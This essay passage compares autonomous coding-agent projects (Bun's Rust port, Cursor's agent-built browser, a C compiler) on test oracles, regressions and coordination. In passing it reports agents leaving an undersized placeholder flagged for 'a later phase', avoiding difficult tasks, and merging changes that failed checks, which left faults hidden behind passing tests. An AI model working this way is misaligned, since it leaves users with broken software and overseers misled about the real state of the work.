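By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions in the new version, and the team had fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside an "assert", a check that something is true. The Rust version used a similar check that runs in the developers' debug version but not in the released program. Some of these checks also did necessary work. In one case, the released program skipped that work, and a feature that updates web pages during development stopped working properly, though it still worked in the debug version.

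Another fault came from a temporary number that nobody replaced. The old program sized certain blocks of storage at 2,048 entries, but an agent used 64, with a comment saying this was a stand-in until a later phase. This reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. The tests presumably never used that many.

The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release, including a memory leak of about 3 megabytes each time a program used one of Bun's functions for combining files. Some of those fixes were made after the port. After merging, the team ran 11 rounds of automated security review and began testing Bun's parsers continuously with generated input, which led to about 15 more proposed fixes. The 1.4 million checks had therefore missed at least 19 faults.

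Prisma, a database company, had trouble with memory leaks and lost connections in the old version, and one of its engineers says the new version handled the same tests perfectly. Sumner chose to include this endorsement, but Prisma also launched a product on the new version. Claude Code has used the new version since June. Willison (2026) checked this by searching the installed program and found the names of 563 Rust source files. His search confirms wide use, but it isn't an audit of the code.

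### A browser with a weaker oracle

In January 2026, Cursor, which sells a coding tool, tried a less constrained project, building a web browser from scratch. Wilson Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models worked for almost a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Cursor's chief executive wrote that the browser "kind of works", as quoted in Goldman's *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (2026).

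Two days after Lin's article appeared, the blogger embedding-shapes (2026) tried to compile the browser and got 34 errors, as described in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*. None of the last 100 saved changes compiled cleanly, and recent changes had entered the project despite failing its automatic checks. The post suggests that the browser had never compiled, but this evidence is not enough to show that, because 100 changes would cover only six minutes at the system's peak of about 1,000 changes an hour. Willison's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, which has the same title as Lin's article, describes building and running the browser after Cursor had added instructions.

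The code was broken partly because Cursor chose to tolerate errors. Lin later explained in *Towards self-driving codebases* that requiring every change to be correct had nearly stopped the work. Many agents would try to fix the same small error and overwrite one another's repairs, as Carlini's agents did on the Linux kernel. Carlini used GCC to give each agent a different bug. Cursor instead let the agents continue with errors in the code and relied on other agents to fix them soon afterwards. Lin says the error rate stayed small and steady, but suggests that a finished version would need a separate clean-up.

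Neither of Lin's articles describes a check as strong as GCC or Bun's tests. An existing browser could have provided a reference for many pages, but two browsers can display a page slightly differently without either being wrong, so matching their output is harder than comparing numbers. The instructions also left important decisions open. The agents worked on obscure features, neglected speed until Lin asked for it, and used outside components that he had expected them to write themselves. Their first design for a simple browser was unsuitable for a full one, which Lin blames on his original specification.

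| | C compiler | Bun port | Cursor's browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main check | Test suites, real programs and GCC | The old program and its tests | Compilation and other agents' judgement |
| How the work divided | By failing test, then by kernel file | By source file, compiler error and failing test | Planning agents created tasks for workers |
| Information kept between sessions | Progress notes, failed approaches, claimed tasks | Translation guide, data table, error lists | Rewritten notes, workers' reports |
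| Agents at once | 16 | Up to 64 | Several hundred |
| Main human decisions | Goal, parts of the design, tests | Translation rules, order of work, when to merge | Goal, agents' roles, revised instructions |

The browser entry for checks covers only those Lin describes, and his team may have used others. The projects also used different models, and Cursor never intended the browser for outside use, so its weaker result can't be attributed to the oracle alone. Another Cursor experiment offers a closer comparison. Agents converted part of the company's existing product from one web framework to another, changing several hundred thousand lines in about three weeks. That project already had automatic tests, and the result passed them, although Lin says it still needed careful review.

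The whole of Bun was broken for days during the port, so broken code along the way doesn't distinguish the successful projects from the browser either. Sumner's agents did have a clearer stopping point than the agents in Cursor's final system, because they had a fixed list of errors and tests to work through until none were left.

More agents weren't always better. In Cursor's first system, agents coordinated through a single shared file that only one could change at a time. Agents failed to release it, and twenty agents did the work of one to three. They also avoided difficult tasks, because no agent was responsible for them. Carlini's agents used a separate file for each task, so an agent could claim one without making the others wait. Cursor later made planning agents responsible for parts of the project and had workers report to them. This solved most of the coordination problems but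 didn't provide a better way to test the browser.

### The charge of hidden faults

Jason Gorman argues in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?* (2026) that apparent successes like these are usually failures that the people in charge haven't looked closely enough to notice. He writes that Cursor's browser and Anthropic's compiler "didn't work".

This is too strong for the compiler. The SQLite it compiled gave correct answers, and it passed hundreds of thousands of new tests after 11 repairs. But Gorman is right that passing tests can hide a great deal, since the same compiler had been getting about one in seven random Csmith programs wrong. He suggests mutation testing, which means deliberately introducing small faults into a program to see whether its tests fail. If they don't, they would also miss a real fault in the same place. Gorman gives no mutation testing results for the browser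 or the compiler.

All three accounts come from people with a stake in the outcome. Carlini and Sumner work for the company that makes Claude, and Lin works for one that sells coding agents. They report embarrassing details, including the regressions, the empty functions and the failed designs, which makes their accounts more believable. But each chose which project to publish and which results to emphasise. On the evidence here, outsiders have tested the compiler's output much more thoroughly than they have tested Bun. The strongest outside evidence for Bun is that people use it.

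These projects are weaker evidence against Gorman's other claim, that nobody has shown agents working reliably on their own over long periods. Sumner supervised his agents closely, and Carlini left the coding to his agents but kept adding tests for the mistakes he saw. Each project is also a single attempt, so neither gives a success rate. Carlini had also tried the compiler with earlier models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5's compiler passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program.
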